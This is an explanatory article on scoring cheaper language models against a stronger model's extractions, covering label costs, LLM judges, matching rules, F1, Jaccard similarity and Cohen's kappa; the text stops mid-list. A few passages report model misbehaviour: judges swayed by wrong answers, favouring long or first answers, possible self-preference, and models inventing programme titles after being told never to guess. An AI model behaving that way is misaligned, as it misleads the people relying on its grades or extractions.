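# Using a Strong Language Model's Outputs as Ground Truth for Scoring Weaker Models

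## Why model outputs are used in place of human labels

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies and researchers also use these models to extract specific information from documents.

That job is extraction, which means reading a text and returning items from it, such as names, claims, values or labels. The model gets the document and a description of what to look for. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests models on loan agreements of 100 to 250 pages. The model has to fill in 13 fields for each agreement, such as the borrower's name and the sum lent. For the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with their regulator, there are 369 fields. A small task may require only one label per text, such as whether a tweet is about politics.

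Models vary widely in price, so anyone with a hundred thousand documents to process would like to know whether a cheap one is good enough. To find out, evaluators compare the output of the model under test, called the candidate model, with a set of answers treated as correct, called the reference. The candidate is usually the smaller or cheaper model. Traditionally, people wrote the reference by hand. Evaluators now often take it from a stronger model, called the reference model, and score the candidate by how much its items overlap with the reference model's, using measures such as Jaccard similarity and F1.

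### The price of a human reference

Model outputs are used mainly because human labels are expensive. *CUAD* (2021) is a collection of more than 500 contracts in which legal experts spent a year marking 41 types of important clause. Each law student who worked on it first had 70 to 100 hours of training, then followed over 100 pages of rules. The paper values the dataset at more than $2 million, assuming at least four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, five to ten minutes per review, and $500 an hour. That figure depends heavily on the hourly rate, but the reviews alone would take about 3,100 to 6,200 hours.

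Even a small collection can take many hours to annotate. The 35 documents in *ExtractBench* took 67.9 hours, and seven company filings accounted for 56 of them, at eight hours each.

*LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of human and model labels for one project. The project aimed to identify which earlier methods each methods paper at 17 AI conferences over eight years used as baselines in its experiments. A doctoral student needs three to ten minutes to extract this from one paper. Wu and colleagues estimate that doing so for 112,996 papers, plus a quicker sorting task beforehand, would cost $63,200 to $208,500 in wages at $10 an hour. Running a model over the same papers costs less than $700. The human figure is on the low side because it assumes one annotator per paper, while they used two for the sample they labeled by hand.

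Annotators with less training charge less per hour, but the work multiplies if each text needs several of them. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had several kinds of annotator label opinions in German restaurant reviews. They paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, £9 an hour. When they used students, three of them labelled each sentence independently, and only labels chosen by a majority went into the final set. Models also label faster, and their work is easier to redo. When the definition of a field changes, people have to go back through the documents, whereas a model needs a new prompt and another run. Human labels also contain errors, despite their cost.

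### Origins in 2023

Two papers from the first half of 2023 did much to establish the idea that a model could replace human labellers. In one of them, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles that trained research assistants had labelled for relevance, topic, stance and framing. They gave the same instructions to ChatGPT and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On average, ChatGPT's labels matched the research assistants' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

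ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers, who were not very good at the job. Its accuracy on the relevance tasks ranged from 59% to 83%, and Gilardi and colleagues counted only texts on which the trained annotators agreed with each other, which leaves out the hardest ones. ChatGPT was still scored against human labels in this study. But the result suggested an obvious next step, which was to have a model produce the reference labels that researchers had been paying crowd workers to produce.

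Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a travel blog post. They gave a question and two answers to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and asked it which answer was better. Its choices agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They called the method "LLM-as-a-judge", which became its common name.

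Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) found them in under 1% of research papers on text generation before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported any check of the judge against people. These counts come from data that three language models extracted from 14,171 papers, 110 of which researchers labelled by hand to check how reliable the extraction was.

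### The check and the score

Yang and colleagues' procedure contains half of the method, which consists of two comparisons. First, people label a small sample of documents, and the evaluator checks the reference model's output against their labels. Then the reference model labels a much larger collection, and the evaluator scores the candidate model by comparing its output with those labels.

*LINEAGE* follows this pattern closely. To check the model's accuracy, annotators went through 150 papers and recorded 970 cases in which a paper used an earlier method as a baseline. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of moderate size, found 93.7% of these cases, and 92.2% of what it returned was correct. Wu and colleagues then ran it over the full collection, cleaned the results, and used the resulting 164,948 links between papers as the answer key for scoring 19 literature-search systems. A person could have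 checked only a small fraction of these links. The reported accuracy is slightly overstated because the same 150 papers were used to choose the best of a dozen variants of the extraction procedure.

The evaluator wants to know how well the candidate model would agree with human labels. Measuring this on the large collection would require the human labels that the method is meant to avoid, so the evaluator usually infers it instead. If the reference model agrees with people and the candidate agrees with the reference model, then the candidate presumably agrees with people too.

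A candidate model's agreement with the reference model can understate or overstate its accuracy. Where the reference model is wrong, a candidate that answers correctly loses credit, while one that makes the same mistake gains credit. How often each happens depends on which items each model gets wrong, which can't be determined from the reference model's error rate and the candidate's agreement rate.

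*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) measured all three sides of the triangle on the same material, so its results show how well the inference would have held. Five people, a panel of three leading commercial models, and a panel of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all labelled the same 470 comments from reviews of scientific papers. The main distinction was whether a comment assessed the paper's claims and methods or judged the worth of its contribution. *ReviewMap* reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

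| Comparison | Role in the method | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial panel with people | the check | .686 |
| Open-weight panel with commercial panel | the score | .836 |
| Open-weight panel with people | the quantity wanted | .633 |

An evaluator with only the first two rows would have had to guess the third. Taking the score at face value gives .836, which is far too high. Multiplying the two numbers, which assumes that agreement falls by a fixed proportion at each step, gives .57, which is too low. The two panels agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, and they differed from people in the same direction: each put 75 comments in the "worth of the contribution" class, where people put 51. Only the third comparison shows that the damage in this case is modest. In plain percentages, the open-weight panel matched the human majority on 90.0% of comments and the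 commercial panel on 91.5%, so a team that chose the open-weight models because of the score would have lost little accuracy.

### Answers and verdicts

A reference model and an LLM judge are easy to confuse, and the same model can serve as both. An LLM judge reads an output and evaluates it. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a judge that receives the item to assess, the criteria and, optionally, a correct answer to compare against. The judge returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation. A reference model does the extraction task itself from the source document, without seeing the candidate's output. A separate matching rule then determines which of the candidate's items count as the same as the reference model's.

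An evaluator can generate a reference answer once and reuse it for any number of candidates, whereas a model used as a judge has to run again on every new output. The two methods are also prone to different mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but marked wrongly after reading the chatbots' incorrect answers. In 20 such gradings, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one. They also found that judges tend to favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first. A reference model can't be swayed in these ways because it doesn't see the candidates' answers.

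Evidence about the mistakes that judges share with the models they grade does apply to reference models, because checking whether an answer matches a model's own is a way of judging it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as the same. Its "judge" is a model that has answered a set of multiple-choice questions, and another model's answer counts as correct if it matches the judge's. The judge therefore accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same error, and rejects the right answer to any question it got wrong. These are the two failures described above for a reference model.

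Many evaluations use both human labels and model outputs. In *ExtractBench*, people wrote the reference, and a language model helps match answers against it by checking whether two free-text entries mean the same thing and pairing up the items in long lists.

### The practice in 2026

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running AI agents that rewrite their own instructions to get better scores. One of the test sets has 54 directories of code, each with a mark for quality. Senior engineers marked 15 of them, settling disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its marks were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a five-point scale, and had it mark the other 39. This is a grading task rather than an extraction task, but the model's outputs replace human labels in the same way. The 0.3 figure was measured on the directories used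 for tuning, so the model's error on the other 39 could well be larger.

Wahi acknowledges that, for most of the test set, the results measure agreement with a model's marks and only indirectly with human judgement. Wahi's central argument is that language models should not have the last word in evaluation, but Wahi admits that this benchmark gives it to a model because the alternative was to have no benchmark.

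The second case is a company's account of its own work, and is closer to ordinary commercial use. Kummer's *How Far Have Open-Weight LLMs Come?* compares models for a product that reads 8-Ks, the notices in which American companies announce significant events, and extracts "red flags" such as a debt default and "green flags" such as a new contract. The company had no human answer key because the product is meant to replace labelling filings by hand. Instead, it gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each filing along with everything the competing models had found in it. Gemini produced a single list, which the company then kept fixed as the reference. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found 73% of the red flags on the list at $2.27 a run, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 found 68% at $0.34.

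Gemini also did the grading, and the list drew on the candidates' own findings, which risks circular evaluation, where part of the agreement is built in. Kummer tried two other graders, one of them a simple word-matching program, and the broad ranking stayed the same. Finally, someone at the company checked all 39 red flags on the list against the filings and judged 34 sound, four debatable in their severity and one mislabelled. The reviewer also found two significant flags missing from the list. A candidate that reported either of them would have received no credit for it.

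## How two sets of extractions are compared: matching, Jaccard similarity and F1

Scoring a candidate against a fixed list of answers, like Kummer's list of red flags, takes five steps. The evaluator normalises the items in both lists so that stray spaces and capital letters don't count as differences, then uses a matching rule to determine which items are the same. Next, the evaluator counts the matches and errors, computes a score for each document from those counts, and averages the scores over all the documents. Each step is simple but involves choices, some of which change the score more than switching models does.

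### Counts and formulas

After matching, every item belongs to one of three groups. A true positive (TP) is an item that appears in both lists. A false positive (FP) is an item that the candidate returned and the reference lacks. A false negative (FN) is an item in the reference that the candidate didn't return. In open-ended extraction there is no sensible way to count the items that both lists leave out, because a document fails to mention endlessly many things. That rules out plain accuracy, and evaluators use these four measures instead:

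- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Jaccard similarity, J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. If the reference has 100 items and a candidate returns only one of them, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.01. The ordinary average of those is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

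The formulas for F1 and Jaccard similarity differ only in that F1 counts each true positive twice. Either score therefore gives the other:

- F1 = 2J / (1 + J)
- J = F1 / (2 − F1)

F1 and Jaccard similarity rise and fall together, and on a single document they always rank candidates in the same order. F1 is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. Bertels, Eelbode and colleagues (2019) show in *Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation* that the gap is never more than 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, which it reaches when Jaccard similarity is 0.41 and F1 is 0.59. They compare sets of pixels in medical scans, and people who work with images usually call F1 the Dice score and Jaccard similarity "intersection over union". Comparing one paper's F1 with another's Jaccard similarity makes the first paper's result look better than it is, because a Jaccard similarity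 of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

Grove Karl Gilbert devised Jaccard similarity in 1884 to score predictions, and Paul Jaccard and Taffee Tanimoto each later devised it independently. F1 has the same formula as an ecological measure that Lee Dice published in 1945 and Thorvald Sørensen published in 1948.

### A worked example

Suppose people read a document and make a list, H, of ten items, numbered 1 to 10. The reference model returns a list, S, of items 1 to 9 and a false item, x. Candidate W returns items 1 to 7, x, and another false item, y. Candidate V returns exactly items 1 to 10.

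| Comparison | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S against H | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| W against S | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| W against H | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| V against S | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| V against H | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

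W's Jaccard similarity is 0.73 when scored against the reference model's extractions and 0.58 against people's. W's false item x counts as a match because the reference model made the same mistake, and missing item 10 doesn't lower W's score because the reference model missed it too.

V makes no errors but scores only 0.82, because it loses credit for returning item 10 and for leaving out x. It still scores higher than W, but the gap is only 0.09, and it would be 0.42 if both were scored against the human list. A third candidate that copied S exactly, including its mistakes, would score higher than both, at 1.00.

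It is no coincidence that V's 0.82 is also the reference model's own score against people. Swapping the two lists in a comparison turns false positives into false negatives and precision into recall, but leaves F1 and Jaccard similarity as they were. A perfect candidate therefore always scores exactly what the reference model would score against the human list, and neither number gives any hint as to which list contains the errors. (Nor does either subtract the overlap that two lists would have by chance, as Cohen's kappa does.)

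### Normalising the items and choosing their size

The example assumes that it is obvious which items are the same, but real output needs some preparation before items can be matched. Schubert and Bießmann (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, tested models on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme. The models had to list every computer science or mathematics course with its field, name, grade and credits. Before comparing the lists, they removed spaces from the ends of each cell, converted the text to lower case and put numbers in one format, so that 4 and 4.00 became equal. They left misprints in the transcripts uncorrected, so a model that corrected one would be marked wrong on that course.

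They then treated each whole row as a single item. A course with the right field, name and credits but the wrong grade produces two errors, since the candidate's row is a false positive and the row it should have returned is a false negative. The best F1 was 0.509. Deleting the grades from both the reference and the finished outputs raised F1 by anything from less than 0.01 to more than 0.1, depending on the system, and deleting the credits as well raised it further. These gains came from having fewer columns to match in each row, since the models' outputs for the remaining columns were unchanged.

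Scoring each cell separately would be more lenient, but it would give credit for a correct grade attached to the wrong course. Getting such combinations right is often harder than extracting the individual facts. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) had five models extract facts from 52 scientific papers. Mean F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 65.5 for single facts, such as where a study took place, and 42.7 for combinations in which every part had to match, such as a study population and its size. Readers therefore need to know what counted as one item to interpret an F1 score, because that choice can change the score by twenty points or more.

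### Exact and partial matches

How closely two items must match makes an even larger difference. Tan and colleagues scored the same outputs under three rules. The strict rule accepts only exact matches in meaning. The medium rule also accepts answers that add detail to the reference, and the lenient rule also accepts answers that omit detail, such as "children" when the reference is "children aged 5–18 years". For combinations of a group with its size or location, mean F1 was 20.7 under the strict rule, 42.7 under the medium rule and 71.3 under the lenient rule. The models usually had the right group of people but described it in either more or less detail than the annotator had.

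For combinations involving variables and statistical methods, loosening the rule in the same way raised F1 only from 35.8 to 47.2. A looser rule helps when the candidate and the reference use different wording for the same thing, but it does little when the candidate has paired the wrong variables.

In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) compared how much the matching rule and the choice of model affected F1. They had two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the brand, colour, size and material of 200 products, using four prompts. The exact rule required identical text, ignoring capitalisation and outer spaces. The looser rule compared the shorter text with the best-fitting stretch of the longer one and accepted a similarity of at least 80%. Switching to the looser rule raised F1 by 0.121 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.109 for Gemini. Under that rule, the two models'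 F1 scores differed by 0.005.

The looser rule accepted 737 of the 3,172 answers that the exact rule had rejected. Dwivedi and Soni checked 50 of these and judged them all correct. Many clearly are, such as "100% cotton" where the reference has "Cotton". But their examples also include "Purple and silver" for "Purple". Perhaps that product is purple and silver and the reference is incomplete, but the rule would accept the same answer for a product that is purple all over. Read literally, the rule would also match "red" with "textured", which contains those letters.

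An evaluator can give partial credit instead of a yes or no. One way is to calculate the Jaccard similarity between the words in two items before comparing the lists. Stanford RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers*, a guide based on extracting television listings from old newspapers, gives the example of a model that returns "Food Channel" where the reference has "Food Network". The two names share one of three distinct words, so the answer scores 0.33 even though it names the wrong channel.

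A threshold turns word overlap into a yes-or-no judgement. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents*, Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the names of datasets in reports about refugees and conflict. They count a passage the model picks out as correct if its word-level Jaccard similarity to the annotated passage is at least 0.5. This allows small disagreements about where a name begins and ends. For example, "Living Standards Measurement Survey" matches "Living Standards Measurement Survey (LSMS)" because they share four of five distinct words. But "2019 household survey" also matches "2021 household survey", a different survey, because they share two of four. An acronym on its own doesn't match the name it stands for, because they have no words in common.

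Some evaluators compare all the words of a document's output at once instead of matching individual items. In *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026) did this with catalogue records that models wrote for 87 old dissertations at the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford. They also used a second measure, which converts each record into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. In one library format, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1-mini on word overlap (0.257 to 0.223), but GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on meaning (0.869 to 0.830). A library choosing between the two models would have to decide which measure matters more, and there is a good case for using word overlap for a catalogue.

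### Pairing items, and letting a model decide

Once partial matches are allowed, one item can match several others. A candidate that returned the same fact in three wordings could then get three matches for it. To prevent this, evaluators let each item in one list match at most one item in the other. The extra wordings count as false positives.

*SCRIBES* (2025) compares sets of triples, which are facts in three parts, such as a film, the word "director" and a name. It first measures how many characters each candidate triple shares with each reference triple, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A language model then judges whether the two triples in each pair mean the same thing. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025), a related paper on web pages, uses the same two stages, with Llama 3.1-70B as the judge, and reports a manual check of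 150 of the pairs.

This two-stage design uses a language model because comparing letters or words can't establish that "BMI" and "body mass index" mean the same thing. The model can also reject pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. However, it checks only the pairs formed by the character comparison. If that comparison matches an abbreviation with the wrong term, the model will reject the pair but never check the correct one.

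Using a model to match items also adds a second model's mistakes to the score. Tan and colleagues used a language model for all their matching and tested it on 100 pairs. Two people independently labeled each pair as an exact match, too detailed, not detailed enough or no match. They chose the same label for 93% of the pairs, and the model's label was the same as theirs for 85% of those. The sample contained equal numbers of pairs with each of the model's four labels, but some labels are more common than others in the whole collection, so the error rate there could be higher or lower.

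An error rate of this size doesn't necessarily change how candidates rank. If the matching model is equally lenient with all of them, all the scores rise and the order stays the same. *SCRIBES* reports that scores from the language model and scores from character similarity alone followed similar trends across the models it tested. The ranking could be wrong if the matching model is more lenient with one candidate's phrasing than with another's, which is a form of self-preference if the favored phrasing resembles its own.

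### A different rule for each field

Different fields need different matching rules, because one wrong digit makes a contract number wrong, but "Corp" in place of "Corporation" is fine in a company name. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and colleagues therefore attach a rule to every field. Identifiers have to match exactly. Sums of money can differ by a small margin, 0.1% by default. Other text fields can contain a few typing errors, and for free text the benchmark uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether two answers are equivalent. A subject expert can add instructions for a field, for example that "Inc" and "Incorporated" are the same.

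Lists of records, such as the athletes in a table of sports results, need an extra matching stage. Gemini receives both lists and returns the matched pairs, the unmatched reference records, and the unmatched candidate records. These three groups determine the list's precision, recall and F1. The program then scores each matched pair field by field, using the rule for each field.

Scoring lists can cause a problem similar to the one with whole rows. In the sports documents, 90% of the outputs were in the required format, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues explain that the list scoring penalises differences in how the athletes' records are arranged, even when most of the individual values are right. Their framework does at least record these scoring decisions next to each field's definition, where another evaluator can find and change them.

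### Averaging over documents

There are two common ways to combine results from many documents into one score. A macro-average is the mean of the scores for each document, so every document has the same weight. A micro-average is a single score computed from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all documents, so every item has the same weight. The same choice arises when combining results across fields or types of document. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a study of extraction for a literature review, reports both a pooled figure and an average over its eight kinds of data.

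Tan and colleagues averaged over papers so that a few papers with many results would not dominate. *ExtractBench* shows how much the choice of average can change a score. Six models released in 2025 got 4.6% of all fields right, counting every field equally, but 84% of those fields came from company filings, on which every model failed to produce usable output. Averaging the pass rates of the five types of document instead gives 21.6%. For someone processing only company filings, the relevant figure is the 0% pass rate on those documents.

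When precision, recall and F1 are each averaged over documents, the average F1 can be lower than both of the other averages, even though an F1 computed from one set of counts always lies between precision and recall. This may explain Schubert and Bießmann's results for the model Gemma3, which has a precision of 0.021, a recall of 0.018 and an F1 of 0.015.

A more serious effect is that F1 and Jaccard similarity may no longer rank candidates in the same order. Suppose two documents have five reference items each. Candidate A gets everything right in one and everything wrong in the other, so its mean Jaccard similarity and mean F1 are both 0.50. Candidate B returns five items for each document, three of them correct. That gives three true positives, two false positives and two false negatives per document, so its mean Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43, and its mean F1 is 6/10, or 0.60. B therefore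 scores higher than A on mean F1 but lower on mean Jaccard similarity.

This happens because F1 exceeds Jaccard similarity most in the middle of the range and equals it at the ends, so a candidate with middling results everywhere does relatively well on F1. For the same reason, the conversion formulas don't apply to averages. Putting A's mean Jaccard similarity of 0.50 into the formula gives an F1 of 0.67, but its actual mean F1 is 0.50. The converted figure is only an upper limit on the mean F1. The formulas do apply to scores computed from pooled counts, and the two scores then always rank candidates in the same order.

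Such reversals also occur in practice, though they may be tiny. On one set of 94 brain scans used by Bertels and colleagues, one training method scored higher than another on mean F1 (0.474 to 0.463) but lower on mean Jaccard similarity (0.344 to 0.345). They describe the rankings under the two scores as the same, and a difference of 0.001 is effectively a tie. The choice between F1 and Jaccard similarity deserves more care when one candidate's scores vary widely and the other's are steady.

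### Documents with nothing to find

If neither the reference nor the candidate lists any items, both formulas give zero divided by zero. The glossary entry *Dice coefficient*, from the software company Voxel51, lists three conventions for this case: count it as a perfect 1, leave it out, or count it as 0.

The score given when both sets are empty matters a great deal if most texts contain nothing to extract. Of the 1,706 passages that Macalaba and colleagues used for testing, 1,161 mention no dataset. If two empty sets counted as 1 in an average over passages, a program that never returned anything would score 0.68. If they counted as 0, a perfect model would score only 0.32.

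Macalaba and colleagues pool their counts across passages, which avoids the division by zero, but passages with no dataset still affect the score because a model can return false items there. Precision was 74.1% over all passages and 89.5% over those that contain a dataset, because 144 of the 217 false positives came from passages without one. Recall was 70.5% in both cases. In the World Bank's project documents, where only 7 of 129 passages mention a dataset, precision was 31% on all passages and 100% on those seven. Anyone who wants to run the model over whole reports needs the lower figures.

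A candidate's output can also be missing because the model failed. *Common limitations of performance metrics in biomedical image analysis* (2021) warns that leaving such cases out can produce a much higher average than scoring them as zero. Schubert and Bießmann replaced any output in the wrong format with an empty table, so the model got no credit for it. In *ExtractBench*, the models got 72.9% of fields right in validly formatted outputs, but only 4.6% overall. The 72.9% overstates how well the models would do if their formatting were fixed, because the valid outputs tended to come from the easy documents.

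### Omissions and inventions

F1 and Jaccard similarity treat a missed item and a false one as equally bad, but for many users one is worse than the other. A false debt default in a company's record may do more or less harm than a missing one, depending on who reads it. The simplest remedy is to report precision and recall separately. Macalaba and colleagues also use F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, because false mentions would distort their estimates of which datasets people use.

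When each document has a fixed set of fields, the evaluator can describe errors more specifically. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a field that holds a value, a field explicitly marked as empty, and a field absent from the output. The candidate makes an omission if its output lacks a field that has a value in the reference, and an invention, or "hallucination", if it fills in a field that the reference marks as empty.

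The remaining case is when both extractions have a value for a field and the values differ. Schubert and Bießmann's scheme counts this as both a false positive and a false negative. *From archive to resource* (2026), which describes extracting data from old study reports, counts it only as a false positive, and counts a false negative only when the model returned nothing for a field. Both papers call their score F1, but if a candidate fills in all ten fields and gets eight right, the first scheme gives it a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.80, while the second gives it a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.89.

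Partial credit can reward guessing. Stanford RCpedia describes a test in which models were told never to guess and to return nothing if the print was illegible. GPT-5 complied and scored zero on the hardest listings. Other models made up programme titles and scored above zero, because almost any title shares a few letters with the right one. An evaluator who wants to reward caution has to count blank answers separately. Dwivedi and Soni count a blank answer as correct when the reference is also blank, but this makes the score depend partly on how many fields are empty.

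## Checking the strong model against people

Evaluators check the reference model on an audit sample, a small random set of documents that people also label. The agreement rate means little by itself, because 77% could come from a poor model on an easy task or from a good model on a task where people often disagree with each other.

### Agreement between people

For their survey of text-generation research, Yang and colleagues had models answer four yes-or-no questions about each paper. To check the answers, two researchers independently answered the same questions for 110 papers, and a third settled any disagreements. The resulting answers served as the ground truth for scoring the models' combined output.

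| Question about the paper | Two people with each other | Average person with settled answers | Models with settled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about generating text? | 81.8% | 90.9% | 77.3% |
| Does it use automatic metrics? | 80.0% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| Does it use an LLM judge? | 89.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Does it use human evaluation? | 91.8% | 95.9% | 90.0% |

The average person's figure is calculated from the published figures. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the settled answer, so the average person matches it on all the papers they agree on and half of those they disagree on.

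A fair human baseline lies somewhere between the two human figures. Comparing two people with each other makes each look less accurate than they are, because it counts both people's mistakes. Comparing people with the settled answers makes them look too accurate, since their own labels helped settle those answers. The models score below both figures on three of the four questions. They score above both on whether a paper used an LLM judge, though the gap between 95.5% and 94.5% is a single paper.

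Nearly all the models' errors were false positives. Most of the false positives about metrics and human evaluation came from papers that the researchers didn't consider to be about text generation. When people and models agreed that a paper was about text generation, they also agreed on its use of metrics 92.5% of the time and human evaluation 96.2% of the time.

Most of the models had classed each of the 110 papers as text generation, so Yang and colleagues couldn't use this sample to estimate how many text generation papers the models had missed. They therefore drew another 120 papers from the rejected ones, and both annotators agreed with the rejection for 117 of them. A third sample, of 90 papers, tested the harder task of extracting the results of any comparison between an LLM judge and people. The model and the annotators agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a paper contained such a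 comparison. But the annotators found an average of 13.9 results per paper and the model found 4.3, mainly because converting the PDFs to text had destroyed the tables. A single overall agreement figure would have hidden how much worse the model was at extracting results than at detecting comparisons. Yang and colleagues kept the model's answers to the yes-or-no question and used human labels for the detailed results.

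### Cohen's kappa

Some agreement happens by luck. Two people who label at random agree half the time if there are two equally likely labels, and a third of the time if there are three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

- kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

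Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so the observed agreement, Ao, is 0.70. One of them labels 30 remarks as statements and the other labels 40. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, both would have said "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, Ae, is therefore 0.54, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.35, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement of 70%.

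The correction matters most when one label is far more common than the others. If 95% of remarks are statements, a model that labels every remark a statement agrees with a perfect annotator 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Uneven labels explain how the open-weight panel in *ReviewMap* matched people on 90% of comments with a kappa of only .633.

### Lists with no fixed number of possible items

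To calculate kappa, the evaluator has to know how many items both labellers left out. That is easy if the task has a fixed set of fields or labels, but open-ended extraction provides no such count.

Suppose both labellers return d items, one of them alone returns b, the other alone returns c, and neither returns a further a items. Kappa is then:

- kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(b + c)(a + b + c + d) + 2(ad − bc)]

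Dividing the top and bottom by a, and then letting a grow without limit, removes every term except these:

- kappa → 2d / (b + c + 2d)

This is F1, with d as the true positives and b and c as the false positives and false negatives. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) showed that kappa approaches F1 in this way. Intuitively, if a document could yield thousands of different items, two people choosing at random would almost never choose the same one, so there is almost no agreement by chance on the returned items to subtract.

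Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, derive the same limit for medical scans and call it the free-response kappa. In their example, two radiologists looked for abnormalities in full-body scans of 84 children. Both found the same 173 abnormalities, one found another 57, and the other found another 19. If these were the only possible findings, kappa would be −0.13, which is worse than chance. With 17 possible sites in each child, the most abnormalities found in any one child, kappa would be 0.79. It would be 0.815 with 95 sites and is 0.82 with no limit, so the exact number of possible items hardly matters once it is large.

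An evaluator can therefore use F1 on an audit sample as a chance-corrected measure, and can calculate the human baseline the same way by scoring one person's list against another's. If there are only a few possible items, such as ten types of clause in a contract, two random selections will often overlap and F1 will overstate the agreement beyond chance. Ordinary kappa is the better choice in that case.

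Evaluators should also measure agreement at the level of detail at which people will use the data. When Carpentier and colleagues asked only whether each radiologist had found any abnormality in a child, kappa rose to 0.92, because two radiologists who had found different abnormalities in the same child now counted as agreeing. An evaluator who checks only whether the model and a person both found some red flag in a filing would get a similarly inflated result.

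### Sets that partly overlap

Kappa treats two labels as either the same or different. If each document gets a set of labels, two sets that share three labels out of four count as a complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha can take partial agreement into account because it uses distances:

- alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between the labels that different people gave the same document. De is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha has the same scale as kappa but also handles more than two annotators and missing labels.

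*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) defines the MASI distance between two sets as 1 − J × M, where J is their Jaccard similarity and M depends on how they overlap. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a person lists a debt default and a lawsuit as the red flags in a company's notice. A model that lists only the default has a Jaccard similarity of 1/2 and an M of 2/3, so the distance is 0.67. A model that lists the default and a resignation has a Jaccard similarity of 1/3 and an M of 1/3, so the distance is 0.89. MASI thus penalizes an omission less than a conflict, which suits some tasks better than others.

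If two sets drawn at random almost never overlap, De is close to 1 and alpha is roughly the average of J × M over the documents. So chance correction again makes little difference when there are many possible items.

No value of kappa or alpha is good enough for every purpose. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in computational linguistics, but Passonneau argues that the agreement required depends on how people will use the data. When a reference model is used to score candidates, moderate agreement with people may be enough to separate a good candidate from a terrible one, but not to rank two good ones.

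### The alternative annotator test

Setting a model's agreement beside a human baseline still leaves the evaluator to decide whether the model is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes or a no. It leaves out one annotator at a time and asks whether the model represents the remaining annotators better than that person does:

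1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items.
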